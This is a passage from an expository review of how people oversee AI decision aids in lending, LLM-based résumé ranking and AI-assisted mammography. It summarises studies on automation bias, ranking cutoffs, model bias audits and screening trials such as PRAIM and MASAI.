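Officers also need a reason to use what they know in the lender's interest. Car underwriters who wanted to win a customer could offer a risky borrower a cheap loan, and the Chinese officers at first had more reason to care about the number of loans than about their quality. The change in July 2024 suggests that a lender can get better decisions from the same people by changing how it evaluates them. The researchers in the slider experiment didn't know what the lenders' staff were paid for, so they couldn't fully separate better predictions from a willingness to take risks for sales.

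Which cases officers decide also matters. The car underwriters had to decide every application the lender sent them, including many on which they probably had nothing to add. The suppliers could leave most limits alone and change only those they doubted. Evaluators in Wang and colleagues' experiment saw every application in their queue, but contradictions in the algorithm's reasons showed them which ones to examine more closely. No study varied which cases reached the officers while keeping their knowledge and pay the same, so it isn't clear how much of the difference case selection explains.

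## Recruiters who see a language model's ranking

The lending studies didn't establish how much depends on which cases reach the reviewer. In recruitment, software often determines this. An employer with a thousand applications can have a language model read every résumé and rank the applicants, and a recruiter then reads from the top until they have enough people to interview. The evidence on what recruiters do next comes from two experiments, the records of a Danish job site and a set of interviews. None of these studies followed applicants into the job, so they don't show whether the people hired were any better.

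### Why nobody can override a low rank

A recruiter who sees yes/no recommendations can reverse any "reject", but a ranking doesn't mark anyone as rejected. If the recruiter fills the last interview slot after reading the top 60 files, the applicant in 400th place is out, even if they would suit the job, and the recruiter has neither agreed nor disagreed with the software about them.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 applicants are good, and the model places 35 of those 50 in its top 100. If the recruiter reads only the top 100, even one who never makes a mistake can find only 35 of the 50, and can't reverse the model's errors on the other 15. The records may still look like careful review, because a recruiter who interviews ten people has turned down 90 of the model's top 100. But all 90 of those decisions reject applicants the model ranked highly.

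The employer may lose little from this, because 35 good applicants are plenty for ten interviews. The loss falls mainly on the 15 good applicants whose files nobody opened, though the employer also loses if the best applicants were among them. To find out, someone would have to read a sample of files from below the cutoff. In this example, one in 60 unread files belongs to a good applicant, so a random sample of 120 would contain about two.

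Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of AI recruitment systems, point out that recruiters' clicks reflect both what they saw and what they preferred. A recruiter who didn't click on an applicant may have thought them unsuitable, or may never have seen their name. Zhao and Wei add that a model's accuracy on single pairs of applicant and job is little evidence of whether the right people reach the list.

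### The errors a recruiter would have to catch

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on pairs of résumés in which one applicant had all the other's relevant qualifications and one, two or three more. With one extra qualification, the models picked the better applicant in 44% to 93% of pairs, depending on the model and on which AI had written the résumés. With three, the range was 73% to 99%. For most models, the errors were usually ties rather than choices of the weaker applicant. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the newer and larger ones did better, so current models may make fewer of these mistakes.

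In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four other models on 210 résumés. When they removed required qualifications from a résumé and asked each model to check for them, the models detected the omission 26% to 87% of the time. All four models were more likely to pick the stronger of two résumés if it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. The score cutoff that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100 across models, so a score of 60 could mean shortlisting by one model and rejection by another.

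The audits had different results on bias, so a recruiter can't apply a standard correction to a model's ranking. When Castleman and colleagues forced models to choose between equally qualified applicants, several chose white men least often, though GPT-5 was close to even. Roy and colleagues found no overall effect of names, while some earlier audits found that models favoured white applicants.

Some of these errors are also easier for a recruiter to spot than others. Anyone who opens the résumé can see that a qualification is missing. No single file shows whether the order of the applications affected the ranking, so the recruiter would have to shuffle them and run the ranking again to find out. A bias towards one group appears only across many decisions, each of which may look reasonable.

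### How far people follow a biased recommendation

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct a tool that favours one race. They recruited 575 people living in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and got usable data from 528. In each task, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the applicants were equally qualified: two white men, and two men who were both Black, both Hispanic or both Asian. The fifth had a résumé written for a different job, and the researchers dropped any trial in which a participant chose him. In each of the 1,526 trials they analysed, the participant had therefore chosen either both white applicants and one of the other two, or one white applicant and both of the others.

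The researchers simulated the recommendations. To make the bias realistic, they ran résumés through three language models, measured how often white applicants ranked highest, and used those rates for the "moderate" recommendations. In the "severe" version, the tool recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. They also tested both levels of bias in the opposite direction. Each participant did one task without recommendations, then three with even, moderate and severe recommendations in random order.

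The table shows how often the recommendations favoured white applicants and how likely participants were to choose mostly white applicants. The well-paid jobs included nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, and the low-paid ones included housekeeper and usher.

| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs: tool | Well-paid jobs: participants | Low-paid jobs: tool | Low-paid jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
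| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Even | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white applicants | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderately favour the others | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Always favour white applicants | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Always favour the others | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

When the model was moderately biased, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from its recommendations. They resisted slightly when the bias was total, but still followed the recommendations about 85% to 90% of the time. Their own preferences seem to explain little of this. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one.

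In the study by Wilson and colleagues, half the participants took an implicit association test before choosing applicants, and the other half took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use it in bias training. Taking it first seemed to help, shifting choices by about 13% towards applicants who went against the stereotype for the job. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and the significant effect concerned job status, not the recommendations. The test may have made people's choices less stereotyped in general without reducing the tool's influence. People's scores on the test didn't predict their choices.

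Participants who said the recommendations weren't important to them were still influenced by some of them. Severe bias in line with stereotypes moved their choices by just 4 points on average, while severe bias against stereotypes moved them by 49. These participants may have recognised and discounted a familiar prejudice but missed one they weren't expecting. Previous hiring experience made no measurable difference, though few participants are likely to have been professional recruiters.

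Working recruiters might behave differently from the participants, who had nothing at stake and saw only three sets of recommendations, too few to notice a pattern. More importantly, the four serious candidates were equally good, so nothing in the files contradicted the tool, and following it wasn't automation bias in the strict sense. As far as the participants could tell, it was a harmless way to break a tie. In real hiring the applicants differ, and a recruiter has more reason to depart from a bad recommendation. But recruiters face many near-ties and have little time for each résumé. The experiment is good evidence that reviewers can pass on a tool's bias in close cases, but it provides only weak evidence of how often they do so at work.

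### When a better model gives people less reason to check

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, studied professional recruiters and varied the quality of the AI. The argument begins with a simple model of effort. An applicant is either good or not, and the AI's output leaves the recruiter with a probability *P* that the applicant is good. The recruiter can decide on that basis alone. Or the recruiter can inspect the application, which always reveals the right answer but takes effort. If a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and the effort costs *C*, inspecting is worthwhile only when

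*C* < *P* < 1 − *C*

A better tool pushes *P* closer to 0 or 1, so fewer applications fall in the range where checking is worthwhile. Suppose *C* is 0.2. A weaker tool leaves the recruiter 75% sure that an applicant is good, so the recruiter inspects the file and gets the decision right. A better tool leaves the recruiter 85% sure, so the recruiter doesn't inspect the file, and 15% of the decisions are wrong. The accuracy of the final decisions falls from 100% to 85%, and only a perfect tool would bring it back to 100%.

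The recruiter in this example is being reasonable, because following the better tool has a higher payoff (0.85) than checking (0.80). But the employer gets worse decisions. In this model, even algorithm aversion helps, because a recruiter who underrates the tool keeps checking.

Both results depend on Dell'Acqua's simplifying assumption that inspection always finds the truth. If inspection raised accuracy to only 82%, the better tool would still produce better decisions even if nobody checked it. In the model, improving the AI can lead to worse decisions, but whether it does depends on how much inspection improves accuracy.

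To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whether each applicant's mathematical ability was high enough for an interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths skills, which avoids the selective labels problem because the right answer was known for every applicant, including those the recruiters rejected.

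Each recruiter was randomly assigned to work with no AI, a tool that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a practically perfect one. The instructions stated the tool's accuracy. Recruiters practised on 12 applications, with feedback on each. The analysis uses the other 32 applications and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The table combines the average for recruiters without AI with the estimated effect of each tool.

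| | No AI | 75% tool | 85% tool | Perfect tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Decisions that matched the tool | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the better of the two imperfect tools showed no visible improvement in their decisions, although their tool was ten points more accurate. Dell'Acqua concludes that they were less accurate than recruiters with the worse tool, but the evidence for this is thin. The gap in correct decisions was one percentage point, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). The gap was larger on the score that gives more credit for confident right answers, but its statistical significance was only borderline (*p* = 0.05 to 0.06).

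The effort figures are clearer, but they don't quite match the paper's title. Recruiters with the 85% tool took about as long as those with no tool, while the 75% tool made recruiters spend 50% longer on each application. The study's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more of the application, didn't differ significantly between the groups.

The comparison with the tools alone also fits poorly with the idea that recruiters relied on the AI too much. Those with the 85% tool would have been right about 85% of the time if they had always followed it, but their overrides lowered that to 74%. The figures in the table imply that they reversed roughly half of the tool's errors but also about a fifth of its correct recommendations. To improve on a tool this accurate, a reviewer must be nearly six times as likely to reverse an error as a correct recommendation,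 and these recruiters were only about two and a half times as likely. They seem to have overridden the tool often while inspecting no more than people without a tool.

By the same arithmetic, recruiters would have caught about 95% of the 75% tool's errors, which seems too high for people who were right only 72% of the time unaided. The figures for how often decisions matched the tool may therefore be unreliable, but the loss of accuracy with the 85% tool doesn't depend on them.

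Experienced recruiters gained more from the weaker tool than inexperienced ones did, and less from the perfect one. This is consistent with experienced recruiters thinking more independently, which helps only when the tool makes mistakes. In this experiment, letting the 85% tool decide alone would still have beaten every combination of a recruiter and an imperfect tool, so the result isn't a reason to buy a worse model. The recruiters had little chance to use private information, because they were guessing one test score from a short file. They might add more when filling a real vacancy, although the managers who most often overruled a job test tended to make worse hires.

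### Recruiters who could search beyond the list

At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job site, recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for suitable people and invite them to consider a vacancy. Since 2023, recruiters have first seen a list of 100 candidates from an algorithm that compares the text of the job advertisement with each CV. They can work through the list before running their own searches, or skip it. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. Kaya works for Jobindex.

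Recruiters viewed about 106 CVs per vacancy on average and contacted 23 people. They didn't look at the rest of the database for that job, so whom they considered depended heavily on which CVs came up first.

The study measured gender balance by dividing the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted. If recruiters contact 8 in every 10,000 women and 10 in every 10,000 men, the ratio is 0.8, where 1 means parity. To calculate the ratio for the algorithm alone, Kaya and Bogers took as many names from the top of its list for each job as the recruiter had contacted.

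| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list, all candidates | 0.85 |
| – candidates taken from the list | 0.79 |
| – candidates found in later searches | 0.88 |

Unlike Wilson and colleagues' participants, these recruiters didn't reproduce the tool's imbalance. Even among the candidates they took from the list, the ratio was closer to parity than at the top of the list. They couldn't see anyone's name, photo or gender, because Jobindex hides them. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer attention produces fairer choices, because the ratio rose from the CVs recruiters viewed to those they opened, and again to the people they contacted. That fits the numbers, but the study can't show what the recruiters noticed.

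The candidates from later searches were the most balanced group. Searching is also the only way to override a low rank, because it can bring up someone the algorithm left off the list of 100 names.

The claim that people and the algorithm together did better than people alone is less certain, because recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. The algorithm's own top candidates were somewhat more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters used the list (0.71) than across all vacancies (0.70). A rough calculation from these averages gives about 0.68 for the vacancies where they didn't. The two groups therefore differed by about 0.03 before recruiters chose any candidates, which is most of the 0.04 gap between recruiters who used the list and those who didn't.

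Gender balance also doesn't measure how well candidates were selected. The ratio compares all available women with all available men, whatever their qualifications, so it partly reflects which jobs employers were advertising. Jobindex knows how candidates replied but not who was eventually hired. The share of positive replies had almost no relationship with gender balance, so there was no sign that more balanced lists contained people who were less interested in the job.

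### Recruiters who feel in control

For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI at work. Most insisted that they made the decisions, and one said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" But many also described handing over to the AI the steps that determined what they would later see.

One recruiter used an AI tool to filter applications and said she didn't have to double-check whom it removed. Another used a bot that approved about 15% of applicants, and said she could "almost blindly" move those it approved on to an interview. She still felt in control because she gave the bot its instructions and remained responsible for the result. She could overrule the bot on anyone it approved, but she would see the applicants it had screened out only if she looked for them.

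This makes it hard to know how much human review happens. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies said they rejected applicants without human review. A company whose recruiter never opens the files that a filter removes might not count itself in that 21%. Whether a person opens those files matters to applicants and to employers with a legal duty to keep a person involved.

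Recruiters also used AI in the later stages of hiring, to write job requirements, interview questions and scoring guides, and then to summarise the interviews. One recruiter passed these summaries to the hiring manager and said that people very rarely went back to the transcript. A hiring manager who reads only the summary also sees only part of the evidence, and has no reason to suspect that anything is missing if the summary leaves out an applicant's best answer.

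The interviews can't show how common these habits are. The researchers wrote to 560 people, mostly found through job advertisements on LinkedIn, and spoke only to those who already used the tools. People may also describe their work as more careful than it is, though that tendency would make their admissions of not checking more believable.

Some recruiters questioned what they were shown, but not always for good reasons. Several had become suspicious of résumés that matched the job advertisement too well, because applicants now use AI to tailor them. One treated words in bold type as a warning sign. Others relied on gut feeling or a "vibe check". A recruiter who rejects a top-ranked applicant on these grounds is overriding the model based on a guess about who wrote the résumé, rather than on information the model lacks about whether the applicant can do the job.

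## Radiologists who read mammograms with AI

In most breast-cancer screening with AI, a radiologist still looks at every scan, whereas recruiters may never open the files at the bottom of a ranked list. The radiologist may see the model's output from the start, after making a judgement, or only if the output differs from that judgement.

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). If either sees something suspicious, a consensus conference of radiologists decides whether to recall her for more tests. Germany's programme recalls about 42 of every 1,000 women and finds cancer in about 6. A radiologist who called every scan normal would be right more than 99% of the time, so researchers report sensitivity (the share of cancers that screening finds) and specificity (the share of healthy women it clears).

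### Seeing the AI's rating from the start

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested what happens when the AI is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing what a breast scan shows. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was an AI's. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

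| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the AI's rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right where the AI's rating was wrong. These radiologists had more than 15 years' experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Dratsch and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias. But all three groups also departed from correct ratings about a fifth of the time, so they weren't simply copying the AI. Accepting all 40 ratings in the set would have given a score of 70%. If the rates in the table held for that set, the inexperienced radiologists scored about 62% and the very experienced about 71%.

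The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it does so in a clinic. Every mammogram came with an AI rating, so we don't know how the radiologists would have done on the 12 misleading cases without one. The AI was fictitious, and its ratings were wrong in 30% of the later cases. A wrong BI-RADS category doesn't always change a patient's care, because some neighbouring categories lead to the same next step.

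Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), a study of nine people reading brain scans. When an AI raised false alarms, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%.

Radiologists may also be more suspicious of an AI than of a colleague. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, gave four radiologists mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. The odds that they corrected a mistaken first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. They corrected more mistakes when they knew whether a person or the AI had made the marks (19.1%, compared with 13.6%). But final accuracy was lower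 when the AI read first (80.8%, compared with 85.0%), because it raised many more false alarms than the human first readers. The radiologists also dismissed 13 of the AI's correct marks.

AI support can change how readily radiologists flag a scan as suspicious, as well as which scans they flag. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had radiologists read a set of mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and then with it at least six weeks later. With AI, the radiologists flagged 46% of the scans instead of 59%. Specificity rose from 67% to 85%, but sensitivity fell from 84% to 78%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. In ordinary screening, the same changes would mean about 180 fewer false alarms per 1,000 healthy women and one more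 missed cancer per 2,800 women screened, though radiologists probably read differently when cancer is rare.

### Judging before seeing the output

Hiding the AI's output until the radiologist has made a judgement is meant to reduce automation bias. *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (2018), an early study using breast ultrasound, compared this order with showing the AI's assessment from the start. Readers who judged first moved less from their own view. The researchers suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes.

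Judging first can therefore help radiologists keep a correct reading when the AI is wrong, but it can also stop them from correcting a mistake when the AI is right. In the ultrasound study, the AI performed at least as well as the radiologists, so they lost some accuracy by holding on to their first opinions.

Radiologists who see an AI's output don't necessarily look at the scan again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists rated mammograms, then saw the AI's output and could revise their answers. When they changed a rating, they were about as likely to say they trusted the AI more than themselves as to say it had shown them something they had overlooked. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI.

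*Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, cites several studies of chest scans in which reading was faster when radiologists saw the AI's output from the start rather than afterwards, with only slightly worse performance.

### An alert when the radiologist and the AI disagree

Germany's PRAIM study tested a system that interrupts radiologists only when its assessment differs strongly from theirs. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 who were screened at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The sites' 119 radiologists could read each scan in their usual software or in a viewer with AI.

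Radiologists saw the AI's assessment only for scans it classified with high confidence. It tagged the least suspicious 57% of scans as "normal", and radiologists could see this tag in their list before opening a scan. A separate model selected the most suspicious 1.5% for a "safety net". Radiologists first read these scans without seeing the AI's assessment. If they judged one unsuspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and they had to either accept it and change their assessment or reject it. The remaining scans, about four in ten, had neither a tag nor an alert.

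The study counted a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used the AI viewer. The safety net produced the following results among the 260,739 women in that group:

| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| AI rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist judged it unsuspicious and saw an alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Consensus conference recalled the woman | 541 |
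| Further tests found cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group. These 204 cancers were 12% of those found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed them, though the other radiologist reading the same mammograms might have caught some.

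A safety-net alert can only add a suspicion, so it can't lead a radiologist to dismiss a cancer they have already seen, which is a risk when the AI's opinion is visible from the start. Radiologists saw an alert for fewer than 1 in 100 women. They spent a median of 99 seconds on safety-net scans, compared with 30 seconds on scans with no AI opinion.

Nobody yet knows whether the radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts. This is the selective labels problem again, because the programme does no further tests on women it doesn't recall. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow these women for two to three years to see who develops cancer.

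When the AI disagrees with a radiologist, the case can also go to other people instead of back to the radiologist who may have missed something. In another German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), two radiologists read each scan without AI, and the AI's opinion appeared only at the consensus conference. Of the 115 cancers found, 10 were flagged only by the AI, but the radiologists had more cases to discuss and more of them were false alarms. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, similarly used AI to send scans for another review after two radiologists had read them. The extra review found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 cases.

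### When radiologists choose which scans to read with AI

Unlike the safety net, PRAIM's "normal" tag could lead a radiologist to overlook a cancer. Radiologists in the AI group still sent 5.2% of the tagged scans to a consensus conference. These conferences led to 1,905 recalls for further tests, which found 20 cancers, or about one for every 95 women recalled.

The AI also rated scans in the control group, but the radiologists didn't see its ratings. They sent 5.1% of the scans it would have tagged "normal" to a consensus conference, so seeing the tag doesn't seem to have made radiologists much less willing to raise a suspicion. But they found 25 cancers among 107,164 such scans in the control group (2.3 per 10,000), compared with 20 among 154,891 in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000). The tag may have led radiologists to miss a few cancers, but the numbers are small and the two groups of scans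 weren't necessarily alike.

The two groups could differ because radiologists could see the AI's tag before choosing which software to use. Some read the scans tagged "normal" in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this because the AI viewer couldn't at first zoom in on all four images at once, and because using the same software as colleagues made consensus conferences easier. As a result, more of the cancers ended up in the control group. To correct for this, the researchers had to change their planned analysis, giving more weight to scans that had a similar chance of ending up in either group, given who read them and whether the AI had tagged them.

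| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, cancer detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), while recalls were about the same. Before adjustment, the AI group had clearly more recalls, so the conclusion that AI found more cancers without more recalls depends on the adjustment. The method passed several checks, including one that looked for an effect where there should have been none. But it can't rule out that radiologists chose their software for reasons that the tag and their usual habits don't capture.

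More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these would never have caused harm, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment. Detection of invasive cancer rose only from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the AI.

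### Using the AI's score to decide how many people look

Sweden's MASAI trial avoided PRAIM's selection problem by randomly assigning women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single radiologist. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity*. In the other group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

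The trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a review of the field, reports that false positives didn't rise significantly.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results, which cover interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Interval cancers reveal many of the cancers that screening missed, so they provide some of the outcomes that are usually missing because of selective labels. Among 105,915 women, the rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.41), but the trial was designed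 to test whether AI made screening worse. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without was 0.88, and the upper end of its confidence interval was 1.18, just below the limit of 1.20 that the researchers had set in advance.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers in situ, which makes it less likely that the AI was mainly finding harmless disease. Still, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Without AI, many of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, or never.

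MASAI is better evidence than PRAIM that AI can improve breast screening, but weaker evidence about the order of events, because the AI affected both how many radiologists read a scan and what they saw, and the trial can't separate these effects. Most women in the AI group had one radiologist with AI support instead of two without it. The radiologists could see the AI's marks, the arrangement that seems riskiest in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, yet their results were better. Real AI errors may be rarer or easier to spot than the ones invented for that experiment, and the scans most likely to show cancer still had two readers.

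Hospitals also choose the score at which a second radiologist reads a mammogram. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* describes a hospital in Linköping that uses the same software but has two radiologists read the mammograms of everyone who scores 8 or higher, about 30% of women.

### Why accurate predictions didn't help on average

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how radiologists combine an AI's predictions with their own reading, using chest X-rays rather than mammograms. The 227 radiologists assessed cases from 324 patients with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The AI estimated the probability of each condition from the X-ray alone. Because most of these conditions have no definitive test, the researchers counted an assessment as accurate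 if it matched the average opinion of five chest specialists.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, the gap between their own probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but they became no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%, so the radiologists could use information that the AI lacked.

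On average, the gains and losses roughly cancel out. Predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped unsure radiologists but reduced accuracy among those already confident that a condition was absent.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues describe a radiologist's final belief with the formula

log odds of disease = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

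Someone who combined the two perfectly would have *b* = *d* = 1, and would count the AI's prediction as evidence only to the extent that it added to their own reading. The radiologists' *b* was about 0.26 and their *d* about 0.88, so they gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and estimates a 50% probability that the patient has it. An AI estimates 40%. Taken alone, the AI's estimate looks like strong evidence of disease, because it raises the odds sixfold from the 10% base rate. But it may be based on the same shadow, and perhaps the AI would normally give a higher figure if the shadow were a sign of disease. Suppose that only 35% of patients with this pair of estimates have the condition.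 The radiologist should then lower the estimate to 35%. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent, and gives it the weight found in the experiment, raises their own to about 61%.

Giving the AI too little weight would only have made it less helpful. Failing to allow for overlap can move a radiologist in the wrong direction, which explains how the AI could do harm. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this was a risk in 22.5% of assessments.

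These findings may be consistent with those of Dratsch and colleagues, whose radiologists relied on the AI too much, because radiologists can give an AI too little weight overall and still follow it in cases where they shouldn't. The AI in Dratsch's experiment also gave a single category, while the one in Agarwal's gave a probability. Dratsch has suggested showing radiologists how confident an AI is to guard against automation bias, but Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists had that information and uncertain predictions still misled them.

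Having radiologists judge without AI first didn't solve the problem either. In one version of the experiment, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without AI and then again with it. The overall pattern was similar across versions.

### Giving each case to the AI or to a person

If radiologists use AI predictions poorly, a hospital might do better to have either the AI or a radiologist decide each case separately. Agarwal and colleagues used their results to work out who should decide each case: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Few cases were best decided by a radiologist who saw the prediction. The AI alone did better than that when it was confident that a condition was absent, and a radiologist did better without the prediction when the AI was uncertain.

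The right division of work between radiologists and AI depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. A radiologist's time costs about $10 per patient, so for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the AI should decide nearly every case if a miss costs less than $100. If misses are costly enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction.

PRAIM provides a rough test of part of this idea. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the AI had cleared every scan it tagged "normal" without a radiologist reading it. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, recalls would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have had 57% fewer scans to read. The programme would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among the "normal" scans.

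Agarwal and colleagues' calculation covers one condition at a time and assumes that radiologists would read the cases sent to them the same way they did in the experiment. But a radiologist who knows that the AI handles the easy cases may treat every remaining scan as suspicious. The AI was an academic model from 2019, and a more accurate one would probably decide more cases alone.

Radiologists may also change how they use an AI as they get to know it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully. Patients' death rates didn't change, but they are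 too crude a measure to show which explanation is correct. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all of them.

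## How good people's corrections are, and what giving them does to trust

Hospital records couldn't explain why radiologists came to reject fewer of the blood clots an AI flagged. An experiment can separate good corrections from bad ones if the researchers know every right answer in advance. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment with 2,784 people on the research website Prolific.

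### When a correction takes extra work

The participants checked greenhouse gas figures from company reports. On each screen, they saw a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and judged whether the statement was correct. (Scopes are categories of emissions, such as those from a company's own operations or from the electricity it buys.) The researchers wrote the statements themselves and based the errors in them on the kinds of mistakes that language models make on such tables.

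Beck and colleagues showed everyone the same ten tables and randomly varied three things. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong suggestion as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right value. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong. Some participants could earn a £0.75 bonus on top of their £1.95 if they finished in the most accurate tenth. The researchers measured accuracy on the last seven tables, where four of the suggestions were wrong.

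Participants who had to type in the right value made fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68%, compared with 66%). After adjustment for participants' characteristics, the two groups were about equally accurate. The extra work didn't make the final answers worse, although the paper's abstract stresses the errors people let through. Having to type in a value may have deterred some people who had found a real error, and stopped others from rejecting a figure on a vague suspicion. Someone who has to look for the right value may also discover that the AI had already found it.

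Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions made a noticeable difference. A participant who accepted all seven suggestions would have scored 43%, and one who rejected them all would have scored 57%, so 66% to 68% is a modest result. Nobody did the task without suggestions, so we can't tell whether the AI's answers helped or misled people overall.

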